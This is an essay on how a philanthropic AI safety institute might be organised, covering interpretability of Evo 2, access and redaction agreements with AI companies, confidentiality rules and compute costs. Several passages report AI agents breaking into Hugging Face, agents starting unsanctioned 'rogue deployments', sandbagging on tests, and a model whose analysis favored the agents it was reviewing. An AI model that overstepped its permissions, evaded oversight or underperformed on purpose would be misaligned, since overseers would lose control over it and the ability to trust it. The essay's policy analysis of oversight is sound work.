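TopK keeps only the largest features across a whole batch of letters, so a letter that needs more features can have more. Training adjusts the tables *W*₁ and *W*₂ and the lists *b*₁ and *b*₂ to make the rebuilt state *x̂* as close as possible to *x*. Because the network can use only a few features for each letter, each feature tends to represent a recurring pattern.

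The team trained the autoencoder on the model's internal states for a billion letters of DNA, half from organisms without a cell nucleus, such as bacteria, and half from organisms with one, such as plants and animals. According to Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2*, the team tried several layers and concentrated on layer 26 of 32, where it had found the most interesting biology in an initial look.

The next job was to work out what the features meant. In a language model, researchers can often guess by reading the passages in which a feature is active, but nobody can read raw DNA that way. The team started instead from things that biologists had already marked on genomes. To find a feature for genes, for example, it averaged every feature inside known genes, subtracted the averages outside them, and looked at the features with the largest differences. (Researchers find the refusal direction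 in a chat model by the same kind of subtraction.)

Goodfire then checked many of the features against the marked genomes using the F1 score, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). *P* is the share of a feature's activity that falls inside the marked regions, and *R* is the share of marked regions that the feature picks up. A feature that is active everywhere has an *R* of 1 but scores poorly because its *P* is low.

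The features matched a wide range of known biology. Some were active on genes, or at the boundaries between their protein-coding and noncoding parts. Others tracked the helices and sheets that proteins fold into, although Evo 2 was trained only on DNA. One was active on viral DNA inserted in bacterial genomes.

Brixi and colleagues did more than match features to labels. They put mutations into thousands of human genes and found a feature that responded mainly to the kinds of mutation that usually ruin a protein. The gene-structure features also marked out genes in the woolly mammoth genome, which was not in the training data. The virus feature was active on the snippets of virus DNA that bacteria store as a record of past infections. It stayed active when the researchers scrambled the snippets, which suggests that Evo 2 had not simply memorised the viruses.

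Arc released the weights, training data and code, so other scientists could test these results without asking Arc. The autoencoder, *Evo 2 Layer 26 Mixed*, is also free to download. One such test, *LAMBDA*, tried the virus feature on a new set of bacterial genomes. The feature picked out virus DNA cleanly in some genomes but was noisy or active in the wrong places in others. Its average score was 0.636, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, while a conventional classifier built on Evo 2 scored 0.680. The feature is real but less general than the original examples suggest.

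A broader test produced a better result for Arc. *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* reports that the features were easier to interpret than Evo 2's raw internal states in 42 of 55 comparisons. Another group trained its own autoencoders on layer 26 in 31 configurations to help distinguish real genetic variants from errors (*A systematic assessment of machine learning for structural variant filtering*). Outsiders can rarely check a company's findings about its own closed model in this way.

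Arc had access to Evo 2 because it owned the model, and it did not need to protect a product. It needed only compute from a company, and a chip maker has good reason to help people train models. An AI company has much less to gain from letting critics examine its model. Arc also reduced one risk of releasing Evo 2 by excluding from the training data viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus. When the team tried to make Evo 2 produce proteins from human viruses, the results were close to random, though further training might undo this protection.

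An AI safety institute could own a model as Arc does, but it would have a harder time checking what it found. Arc could compare its findings with the genes and protein structures that biologists had spent decades marking. Nobody has a comparable record of where a chat model represents deception. Arc's biologists also wanted Evo 2 itself as a tool, whereas a safety institute would mostly use its own chat model as a stand-in for somebody else's.

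### Whether findings carry over from one model to another

Research on a substitute model is useful only if some of it holds for the model it replaces. Evo 2 is a demanding test of whether methods transfer, because Goodfire developed its techniques on language models such as Llama 3, and Evo 2 was trained on DNA rather than text. The sparse autoencoder worked, but the most informative layer came later than in Goodfire's language models, and researchers needed a different way to label features. Steering, which means turning features up or down to change the model's output, was also considerably harder.

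Specific findings may not carry over even between two sizes of the same model. Brixi and colleagues used Evo 2's internal states to predict which mutations damage BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer. The best predictions came from layer 27 of 32 in the smaller model (about 85% of the way through) and layer 20 of 50 in the larger one (40%). A researcher who relied on the smaller model would have looked in the wrong part of the larger one. This is only one task, but it shows why finding something in an open-weight model is weak evidence about where to find it in a closed one.

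A new set of language models should make such comparisons easier. On November 30, 2026, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released Olmicro, five models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters. They share a design and a training recipe, so researchers can study the effect of size alone. Ai2 also released copies saved during training, which show when an ability appears. But even the largest model is tiny by current standards. Amazon Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, some 400 times as many, and a trend across small models may not continue that far.

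It would be prudent to treat a result from an open-weight model as a good first guess about a closed one, which someone with white-box access then has to confirm. This would suit the small placements that companies now offer, because dozens of people could develop a method at the institute and a team of six could then use it to repeat the search inside a company.

### What Ai2 shows about training language models with philanthropic money

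Ai2 is probably the closest precedent for a donor who wants an institute to train its own language models. Paul Allen founded it in 2014, separately from the biology institute that bears his name. It had about 200 staff in March 2026, and much of its money comes from the Fund for Science and Technology, which is also part of Allen's legacy, according to GeekWire.

Ai2 calls its Olmo language models fully open because it publishes the training data and code along with the weights. This is rare, and Mozilla found that none of the 16 notable open releases it examined included the full data recipe. A researcher with only the weights may be able to find the internal states behind an odd behaviour, but needs the data to trace the behaviour to the training text. Ai2 reports that independent researchers have used its open releases to uncover unintended behaviours and gaps in medical knowledge, and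 to investigate where a model's reasoning ability comes from.

Philanthropy no longer covers all of this. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and NVIDIA committed $152 million over five years, or about $30 million a year. NVIDIA's share is $77 million in money and equipment, according to Jon Peddie Research. The resulting computing cluster near Austin was running by May 2026. *Ai2 gets $5M from Google* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Google added about $5 million and $1.8 million in cloud credits in November. The NSF and NVIDIA award is for models that help scientists, and Google's money is for climate projections, so an institute that pays for compute this way may have less freedom to choose what it trains.

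Ai2 has also struggled to keep its leaders. Its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, left in March 2026 because he wanted to work on AI at the largest scale. GeekWire later reported that Microsoft had hired Farhadi and some of the institute's top researchers. Nathan Lambert, who helped lead the later stages of Olmo's training, left afterwards. *Farewell Ai2* (Lambert, 2026) describes the models as far from the frontier, even compared with others of the same size. It also says that fully open recipes for the later stages of training are about as far behind as they have ever been, and are falling further behind.

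Ai2 is still releasing models, but recent ones are small. *Introducing DR Tulu 2* describes a research assistant with 4 billion parameters, which Ai2 released on December 1. Ai2 still does some work on large models, and in October it published new software for training large models that use only some of their parameters for each token.

### Should an institute train large models itself?

The most obvious objection is cost. Bill Hilf, who chairs Ai2's board, told GeekWire that it is "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". Epoch AI roughly estimates that training Grok 4, a frontier model from July 2025, took 5 × 10^26 operations, about 220 times as many as Evo 2. If Evo 2's computing was worth $11 million, computing at Grok 4's scale would cost about $2.4 billion. Even if newer chips cut that to a quarter, it would use up more than four years of Janelia's budget,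 and the model would already be well behind the frontier.

Supporters of institute-trained models can fairly argue that most interpretability research does not need a large model. Small models cost far less to train, and an institute that needs a more capable one can download it and retrain it for the experiment. This supports training small models but leaves little reason to train large ones.

Training models could also speed up the progress a safety institute worries about. Evo 2's team had to develop a new design to train at that scale, and on very long sequences it ran up to three times as fast as a heavily optimised version of the standard design. Arc released the code publicly. A safety institute that trained large language models would probably make similar discoveries and feel similar pressure to publish them.

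The risk is smaller if the institute stays well behind the frontier and uses known methods, because the leading companies would learn little from it. Smaller developers might still learn a lot. Lambert regards that as a benefit, since it keeps power over AI from concentrating in a few companies. A funder who is more worried about dangerous abilities spreading could see it as a harm. The two would disagree about whether to publish a training recipe even if they agreed on what it would enable.

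If an institute trains a large model, a better open-weight model may be available for free by the time its researchers understand their own. The engineers who trained the model will also get offers from companies with far more compute, as Ai2's engineers did.

Lambert says Olmo doesn't need to beat other models to be valuable. It is most useful as research infrastructure, because people elsewhere can ask detailed questions about how it was trained, and many graduate students are now building on it. Biologists similarly chose to study flies because they are cheap, well documented and easy to alter, even though more advanced animals were available.

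That argument works much better for interpretability than for evaluation. A well-documented small model can help explain how a behaviour arises in training, but a score on an outdated model is little help in deciding whether to release a new one. An institute should therefore download most of the models it studies, and train its own only when an experiment depends on controlling the training from the start. For example, it might train two small models in the same way, except that it removes descriptions of AIs deceiving their developers from one model's training data, and then test whether the other model is more likely to deceive.

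## Agreeing what may be published

An institute that studies open-weight models, or models it trained itself, can publish without anyone's permission. If its staff work inside a company, they see things the company wants to keep secret, and the company will expect some control over what they write. The agreement the two sides sign beforehand determines how much control the company gets.

### What Janelia gives away

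Biology campuses share their work on a scale that would be hard to match under such an agreement. By 2019 Janelia had supplied dyes to more than 900 laboratories, and Addgene had shipped over 4,800 copies of Janelia's GCaMP genes. Rubin and O'Shea also count more than 270 licences for Janelia's hardware, and four microscopes that had reached the market or were being brought to it. People who wanted to build their own instruments could get detailed plans.

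Some biologists do work under limits. A company that sponsors a university study often reviews the paper before publication so that it can remove its own confidential information or apply for a patent. The seed companies' old licences even let them block research altogether. Janelia avoids most of these limits because HHMI pays for all of its research.

Researchers can share a new interpretability method much as biologists share a dye, because they can develop it on an open-weight model and give it to anyone. An evaluation of a company's private model is harder to share. Its main product is a judgement about the company, which the company may dislike, and the evidence for that judgement may be information that competitors want.

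### How METR reported on four companies

The best-documented attempt to deal with this is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside the leading companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited chains of thought. It also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how its staff used and monitored them, and how fast AI was progressing. METR then wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public facts METR could disclose. Finally, METR wrote a single public report that also drew on its tests of released models and on published research.

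No company had the right to approve the public report. METR sent all four a draft a week before the planned publication date, but only as notice, and made small corrections and additions in response. Some earlier agreements had required METR to get a company's approval before publishing an evaluation.

The process therefore let companies control the publication of facts they had supplied, while METR controlled its own conclusions. METR judged that the companies' agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not yet make them very hard to stop, and it expected the danger to grow within months.

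METR made large concessions to get this far. Any company could leave the pilot silently, for any reason, until it had approved the release of its non-public information. It could apparently read METR's private report about it before deciding whether to stay. These terms must have made it easier for companies to join, since joining committed them to very little.

Companies could also redact non-public information from the report before publication, or have METR anonymise it. A redaction statement at the top of the report says that nothing important to METR's conclusions is missing except where the text notes it. But METR decided what counted as important, which it calls a subjective judgement. Some interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without telling the reader.

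METR also admits that its need for good working relationships with the companies affected the work. That need was one reason METR offered the silent exit, and it made METR relatively slow to contest redactions. In some cases METR left out an unflattering claim that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to the main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. One reader commented under METR's summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

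METR stands by its conclusions, and it deserves credit for publishing these admissions when nobody could have forced it to. But readers cannot tell which passages would have been harsher if METR had not needed the companies to take part again.

### What a reader can infer from such a report

Readers can take the overall conclusion as METR's own, because a company could remove a fact that supported it but could not soften the conclusion. The redaction statement also rules out the deception of reaching a reassuring conclusion while knowing of a hidden fact that would overturn it. This protection depends on METR's judgement and honesty, because readers cannot examine the missing evidence.

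Readers can't safely draw conclusions from what the report leaves out. If it contains no criticism of a company, the company may have done well, or METR may have dropped a criticism it considered minor. They also can't use the report to rank the four companies, because METR deliberately avoided helping anyone do that.

Letting companies leave silently can also make the published report misleading, even if every statement in it is true. Suppose ten companies join a review and four of them have a serious problem. If two of those four leave after reading their private reports, the published report covers eight companies, two of which have a serious problem. A reader would put the rate at 25% when it was 40%.

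The distortion may have been small in METR's pilot, because there are only about five frontier companies and four stayed to the end. But nobody outside the pilot can confirm that from a list of the companies that finished. An institute could largely solve the problem by announcing the participants at the start, as OpenAI did in November when it named its four embedded assessors. Outsiders would notice if one of those assessors dropped out.

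### Why deeper access can mean more redaction

The strength of a company's rights over a report does not reliably predict how much it will remove. In the autumn of 2026, METR saw Anthropic leave strong rights unused, and also remove a great deal when its rights were weaker.

A review from October was done under the stricter terms. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that Anthropic could redact any part of their review or veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But their only evidence was Anthropic's internal risk report, and they describe the review as relatively lightweight.

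In November METR published a much deeper study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could again redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose that it had done so and whether any findings depended heavily on the redacted material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic this time removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

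Anthropic's redaction rights did not stop METR from publishing unwelcome findings. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

An institute that negotiates for deeper access should likewise expect its evaluators to have better evidence for their conclusions and the public to see a smaller share of it. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), recommends that evaluators be as open as they can by default, publishing enough for others to judge the quality and limits of an evaluation and, where feasible, to repeat it. Outsiders lack the evidence to repeat METR's November study, but the table helps them judge its limits.

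One remedy is for an institute to have a second evaluator check the redactions in its reports, if the company agrees to let another group see the full version. Readers would then have two opinions on whether the missing evidence mattered. In October 2025 Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by its models, with some passages removed. METR (2025) reviewed the report and judged that Anthropic had, on balance, adequate public reasons for the cuts and had marked them accurately.

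### The terms of the OpenAI investigation

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, to study how its agents had behaved when they broke into Hugging Face. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood did the work. Their findings fill 91 pages, while OpenAI's own technical report has 37, according to Fortune (2026).

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) details the agreement, which allowed the investigators two days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI later invited them back twice, and by mid-August they had spent six days there.

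OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. Six closely resembled questions METR had already published for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. Some of METR's other published questions fell outside the scope. The investigators did not examine whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how their behaviour had arisen in training. They also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response to the incident.

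OpenAI also set the investigation's dates, June 26 to July 13, although it had described related activity in May and further damage to its own systems after July 13. It gave reasons for both dates, for example that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was on July 13.

About 95% of the agents ran on an internal model that the investigators could not query. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could read what the model had done but could not test what it would do if they changed the task. They also could not search OpenAI's systems and had to ask for data, though OpenAI supplied more on several occasions and let them question nine of its researchers.

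On the first two visits, the three investigators worked from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, they received a much more complete set, bringing the total to about 1,300. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt, the investigator from Redwood, as writing that their understanding of events "shifted greatly" as a result. If the investigation had ended after the planned two days, they could have published an honest report that was substantially wrong.

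They also had far more text than they could read in six days, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had run about 5% of the agents in the incident, for much of the analysis. METR lists this among the weaknesses of the work, because Sol made mistakes and its analysis often favored the agents.

OpenAI agreed from the start that the investigators could give a general description of the scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. Their private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' chains of thought, but OpenAI limited the public report to 30 quotations. The investigators paraphrased other passages in curly brackets to distinguish them from quotations. They also worked with OpenAI on wording to describe what was missing from the public report.

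OpenAI's feedback covered more than confidential information, and the investigators changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response. Such changes can alter a reader's impression, but a redaction notice would not normally cover them because they remove no facts. The investigators disclosed them anyway, which is good practice.

### Good precedent or warning

The investigators were pleased with the arrangement, which Greenblatt (2026) calls an "excellent precedent" in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Without being required to, OpenAI let outsiders in while its own investigation was still running, gave them more than a thousand transcripts with the reasoning intact, and asked its staff to answer questions during a busy period.

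But the investigators acknowledge that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting anyone in after the next incident, and that this concern affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They say they stand by their main claims.

Jackson and Ford object that OpenAI, the company responsible for the incident, decided who would investigate it and what the investigators would see. They accept that there could be legitimate reasons for the limits, given how much material there was and how little time.

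Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reports that Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want Congress to create a federal investigator with powers like those of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes in the United States. The board can subpoena evidence, talk to employees and hire outside experts, and aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records. An AI version could compel companies to hand over documents and give testimony. To protect companies, it would investigate only certain kinds of incident, limit each investigation to the incident that prompted it, and keep some confidential information secret by law.

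The two sides are closer than they may seem. Jackson and Ford report that Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, also thinks the public should not have to rely on companies to invite outsiders or share data voluntarily. The investigation was clearly better than an account from OpenAI alone, but voluntary investigation has a serious flaw as a permanent system, because the company with the most to hide is the least likely to invite investigators.

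A private institute cannot get subpoena power by contract. It can ask for some of the same protections, such as a promise to preserve the records and the model after an incident, and the right to choose which transcripts its staff read. If Congress created an agency with subpoena power, the institute could also lend it experts, who could then rely on the agency's legal powers.

### A checklist for the access agreement

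An institute should settle these clauses in writing before its staff see anything confidential. The second column shows what each clause protects, and the last lists signs of a bad clause that a funder or reader could look for.

| Clause | What it protects | What to ask for | How a bad one shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The freedom to investigate the question that matters | The institute drafts the questions and chooses its own samples. It can request data from outside the agreed dates and report any refusal. | The company picked the dates and the transcripts, or an obvious question is missing and nobody explains why. |
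| Veto | The conclusions | The company can correct errors and remove its secrets, but cannot block the report or rewrite its conclusions. | The contract requires the company's "approval" of the report, or an announced study never appears. |
| Redaction notice | The reader's ability to judge what is missing | The institute can disclose that the company removed something, the kind of evidence it was, the company's reason, and whether a conclusion depends on it. | The report has no statement about redactions, or has one that leaves out changes to emphasis and tone. |
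| Timing | The chance to influence a decision while it is still open | The company has a fixed number of days to review the draft, after which the institute can publish. Extra data brings extra working time. | The review drags on until the company has released the model, or the report blames major gaps on lack of time. |
| Exit | The reader's knowledge of who left and why | Both sides announce the project at the start. Either can leave, but the institute can say when this happened and give its reasons without revealing secrets. | The public learns who took part only when the results come out. |
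| Payment | The institute's independence | The company pays no fees. The institute buys its own computing where it can and discloses any free credits. | The company pays on approval of the report, or the report does not mention who paid for the computing. |

An institute can concede some of these clauses more readily than others. If it badly needed access, it could accept a narrow scope, provided it could tell readers how narrow the scope was. Critics of the OpenAI investigation could identify its weaknesses so quickly because the investigators had the right to list them. Without that right, a limited investigation can look complete, and an institute would do better to decline the agreement.

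The institute should also refuse to give a company a veto over publication, even if the company has never used one. The public would see only the reports the company allowed, and could not tell from them whether it had blocked others. The possibility of a veto can also influence what evaluators write. If a company insists on review, the institute can offer a week's notice of the draft, as METR did in its pilot.

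A well-funded institute could be more financially independent of AI companies than most evaluators are today. METR accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier companies, but it uses large amounts of free model access. It estimates that the team used about $400,000 in free credits in the OpenAI investigation alone. That is about 0.3% of Janelia's annual budget, so an institute with the same budget could easily have paid for the credits.

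Money alone would not have been enough, because the investigators needed to process text much faster than OpenAI's initial limit allowed. OpenAI raised the limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. An agreement should therefore guarantee enough capacity for the work, whoever pays for it. Otherwise, the company could slow an investigation without formally refusing anything.

Evaluators without an endowment may need another source of money. Tech Policy Press published a proposal for frontier companies to start a common fund for independent assessments through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and pay into it. No evaluator would then depend on the one company it was examining, though all would still depend on the industry. An institute with its own donors could stay out of the fund and leave the money to smaller groups.

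An interpretability group can protect itself further by publishing its method before entering the company. It would develop the method on an open-weight model, release the code, and list both in the agreement as work that the company has no right to restrict. The company could then redact findings about its own model, but other researchers would already have the method.

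## Keeping company secrets inside a shared institute

An access agreement with a company settles what an institute can tell the public. Staff must also keep the company's secrets from one another, because a colleague in the next office may be working with a rival, and this is hard in a building designed to get people talking to each other.

### How Janelia gets scientists talking

Janelia's *Research Facilities* describes a campus where people keep running into colleagues on the way between lab, office, meeting room and fitness center. The dining hall serves meals during a short period so that the tables fill up. Scientists from every group share an imaging center, a computer cluster and a workshop that designs and builds instruments.

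Small groups give researchers a reason to consult each other. A new group leader with two paid scientists can't also be an expert in chemistry, microscopy and software, and has to ask someone down the corridor. Much of what they share is unfinished. Looger, for example, passed around early versions of GCaMP long before he had a tool worth publishing.

The building's own contribution is harder to judge. Janelia's description explains what the designers intended but doesn't measure the results. GCaMP was a success, but Janelia also paid for the work, and one of the labs that tested the early versions was elsewhere. The drift back to individual projects that Rubin and O'Shea described happened in the same building. The layout probably helps people find collaborators they didn't know they needed, but a funder should not expect it to do much without the money and the management.

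### One evaluation under METR's rules

The evaluator METR works under nearly opposite rules. According to a February 2026 description of its policy, METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to single-project only. The levels cover the models it tests and also its relationships with companies, its policy work and its funding. Staff begin the name of every document and chat channel with its level, so nobody has to remember it.

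Suppose an institute adopts these rules, and a company lets it test an unreleased model for three weeks. Six evaluators will measure the longest programming job the model can finish. A specialist in sandbagging, which is deliberate failure on tests, works down the corridor, and at Janelia she would hear about the project over lunch.

Here she is shut out from the start, because only the six evaluators know which company is involved and when the test will happen. They can't even put the company's name in a calendar entry, because the display outside the meeting room would show it.

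When the model arrives, the team gives it an animal codename, such as "sleepy-otter". They use the codename even among themselves and call the developer "the sleepy-otter lab", so the specialist doesn't know which of the developer's published documents might help.

In the second week, the model fails some easy tasks after passing harder ones. The specialist would want to read the transcripts, but only people working on the evaluation can send the model requests or see its answers. The testing platform enforces this, so even a willing evaluator can't make an exception.

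The team then writes a new check for sandbagging. METR's agents, the programs that let a model use tools, are public, and its core staff can see the code that analyses results. But each evaluation gets a secret copy of both that only its own team can open, so the specialist may spend a week writing the same check.

If someone at lunch asks an evaluator whether the team is testing a particular company's new model, the evaluator can't safely say no, even when that is true, because there are so few frontier companies that ruling out all but one reveals the last. METR lists such denials among the easy mistakes, along with holding sensitive conversations in poorly soundproofed rooms and forecasting on public prediction markets about things staff may have inside knowledge of.

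The specialist can read the public report once it is published, without anything the company has removed. If she asks how the company compares with its rivals, the evaluators can point to specific published results. Under METR's rules, staff should avoid sweeping remarks, such as that no other lab comes close, except in official statements. They must base anything they say about a company on public information alone.

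To get her help, the team could have asked her a general question about detecting sandbagging, because METR shares its methods and tasks more widely among its staff and eventually publishes many of them. Or they could have added her to the evaluation, but she would then have had to keep secrets from her own group.

These precautions make sense, because a thief who breaks into one researcher's account should be able to harm only that researcher's projects. METR also restricts most logins to approved devices, tests its security at least once a year, gets ongoing advice from outside security experts, and rehearses awkward questions with each new employee. But the rules block the kind of help that Janelia's lunches are supposed to produce.

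The same secrecy rules would hinder interpretability research more than evaluation. An evaluator can often describe a problem with a test without revealing anything about the model. An interpretability researcher who shows a colleague even one internal state reveals how many numbers it contains, which is a clue to the model's size. With open-weight models, the researcher can share all of the internals with anyone.

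### The dismissals at OpenAI

Confidentiality also affects the company employees who help an institute. On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni had also worked on that investigation and was working with people outside OpenAI on commitments to ensure that AI models can still be monitored.

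OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a "breach of trust" and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct and did not link the firings to METR. OpenAI also said that each of the three had broken policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (NPR, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). OpenAI has not published details of the violations.

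The researchers give a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, and that it didn't say what he had done wrong. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing the company's intellectual property.

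Wang's case concerned an executive's email. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to OpenAI's safety committees, says that Wang had access to the inbox for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove that access. According to the letter, she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. The letter also says that Balesni kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. All three deny leaking information about OpenAI's model designs to the press.

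Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't said what information it accuses the three of mishandling, the researchers are giving their own side, and METR declined to comment. For an institute, the most important disagreement is over whether the rules were clear. OpenAI says its policies are clear, while the letter says that policies for the Hugging Face investigation "were being developed in real time". Both could be true if OpenAI had clear general rules on confidential information but hadn't worked out how they applied to an unprecedented investigation.

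An institute has to prepare for either version. If the researchers are right, employees can lose their jobs for cooperation their managers encouraged, and their former colleagues will be more careful about what they tell outsiders. If OpenAI is right, an institute that relies on informal contacts may receive material those contacts had no right to share, and could lose its access because of their mistake.

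In both cases, the company should state in writing, before work starts, which employees can talk to the institute, what they can discuss, and who can approve exceptions. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI for much the same thing. The institute should have at least two contacts at each company, so that one dismissal doesn't end a project. It should also keep a record of what it receives and from whom.

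Written rules can be too strict, though. Under the pilot OpenAI announced in November, Apollo Research's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee it has not pre-approved, according to NPR. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. She also said assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal chat. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that the industry has no standards yet for such arrangements.

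Apollo's terms, as Mowshowitz quotes them, also bar it from publishing what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. This is reasonable protection against publishing gossip. The rule on approved employees is more worrying, because an engineer who has noticed a problem may not want to raise it with the employer listening. An institute should try to get the junior staff who run the systems onto the approved list.

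### Ways to divide the institute

A founder could put confidential projects in a closed wing and everything else in an open one, form a separate team for each company, or refuse secret work altogether. The drawbacks below are estimates based on METR's rules and the placements at OpenAI, since no institute of Janelia's size has yet tried any of these arrangements in AI safety.

| | Open wing and closed wing | Separate team for each company | No secret work |
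|---|---|---|---|
| Collaboration | Methods can go into the closed wing, but results often can't come out. | Two teams may see the same fault in rival models without being able to compare notes. | Staff can discuss all their work, but never see an unreleased model. |
| Hiring | Closed-wing staff have less published work to show their next employer. | Each team needs its own engineers, and the company may reject some candidates. | Researchers who want to publish will like it. Those who want to study the strongest models may go elsewhere. |
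| Security | The institute has one area to protect, but a single breach could expose several companies. | A breach should expose only one company, but there are more permissions to manage. | The institute needs ordinary precautions, and care with findings that would help an attacker. |
| Signs of failure | The closed wing has used nothing new from the open wing for a year, or nobody moves between them. | Teams keep building the same tool, or staff can guess which company each team works with. | The institute's warnings regularly come after release, or its evaluators leave for groups with better access. |

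Separating teams prevents many conversations about confidential work. Eighteen people can form 153 pairs. If they work in three teams of six, only 45 of those pairs are on the same team, so about 70% of pairs can't discuss their confidential work. A single closed wing avoids this only if every company lets its secrets circulate there, and rivals are unlikely to agree to that.

Placing staff inside companies will probably lead an institute to form separate teams anyway. OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff for conflicts of interest when it approves them, so it might reject someone who has just worked in a rival's offices. OpenAI's published protocols for assessors also include cool-off periods, which in other industries make people wait before moving between conflicting jobs.

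These placements help the campus because most of the secrets can stay in the company's building. OpenAI, for example, provides Transluce's team with devices and a temporary workspace. An institute that works this way needs only a small closed area on its own campus, for projects that companies allow it to run remotely. It would still have to plan for what staff can't share when they return. Transluce can't publish results about OpenAI's internal-only models, and its staff presumably can't discuss those results with colleagues outside the project.

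An institute that does both interpretability and evaluation research would probably work best as an open building with a few small company teams attached. Interpretability groups and the engineers who build tests would work in the open, on models that anyone can download. Each company team would adapt a private copy of the public tools, as METR's evaluators do. An institute that does only interpretability could begin with no secret work and add a company team when a method was ready to try on a closed model.

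After each project, someone on the team should go through the private copy of the code and move general improvements, such as the new sandbagging check, back into the public version. The access agreement should allow this in advance, because a company has little reason to spend time approving it later. It would also help if one senior scientist, trusted by every company, knew roughly what each team was doing. That person could notice when two teams were stuck on the same problem, though some companies may refuse to let anyone have that role.

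Managers also need to know whether the rules work. METR keeps a log of slips and near-misses, reviews what went wrong, and praises staff who handle confidential information carefully. A new institute should do the same, but it should not assume the log is complete. If a hundred people share a dining hall and nobody reports a slip for six months, they have probably stopped reporting.

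## Buying compute instead of laboratory equipment

Janelia's scientists share equipment, including electron microscopes that a small lab could not afford. An AI institute would spend most of its equipment budget on compute, which goes out of date much faster.

### What each one costs

Thermo Fisher Scientific's Krios, one of the best cryo-electron microscopes, sends electrons through frozen samples and can show how the atoms in a protein are arranged. NIH's grant summary *A New Cryo-Transmission Electron Microscope at Thomas Jefferson University* (2022) puts the price at $5 million to $7 million. Renovation, a service contract and staff often take the total past $10 million. Northwestern University's *A New Era for Structural Biology at Northwestern* reports that a $15 million gift paid for the university's new Krios.

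Running a laboratory instrument can cost more than buying it. *Rational acquisition of laboratory equipment* adds up ten years of costs for a smaller microscope that biologists use mainly to check samples. The microscope costs €2 million and preparing the room €250,000. Maintenance comes to €900,000, supplies to €1.1 million, and one and a half staff to €1.125 million. The total is about €5.4 million, of which the microscope is 37%.

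Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026) puts the price of a GPU at tens of thousands of dollars. Suppose one costs $40,000, including its share of the servers and network. The $10 million that pays for a Krios would then buy 250 GPUs. If each draws 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, and electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, power costs about $1,300 per GPU a year. Three engineers at $250,000 each add another $3,000. The GPU figures in the table use these assumptions.

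| | Krios microscope | Cluster of 250 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $5 million to $7 million, before renovation | About $10 million |
| Running cost | About £500,000 a year in 2019, including a smaller companion microscope | About $1.1 million a year, including engineers |
| Staff | At least one full-time specialist | About three engineers |
| Useful life | Ten years or more | Perhaps three to five years |
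| Resale | Few buyers, and specialists have to move it | Many buyers, but newer chips push the price down |
| Sharing | Researchers book hours or days, one sample at a time | Software divides the GPUs among many jobs at once |

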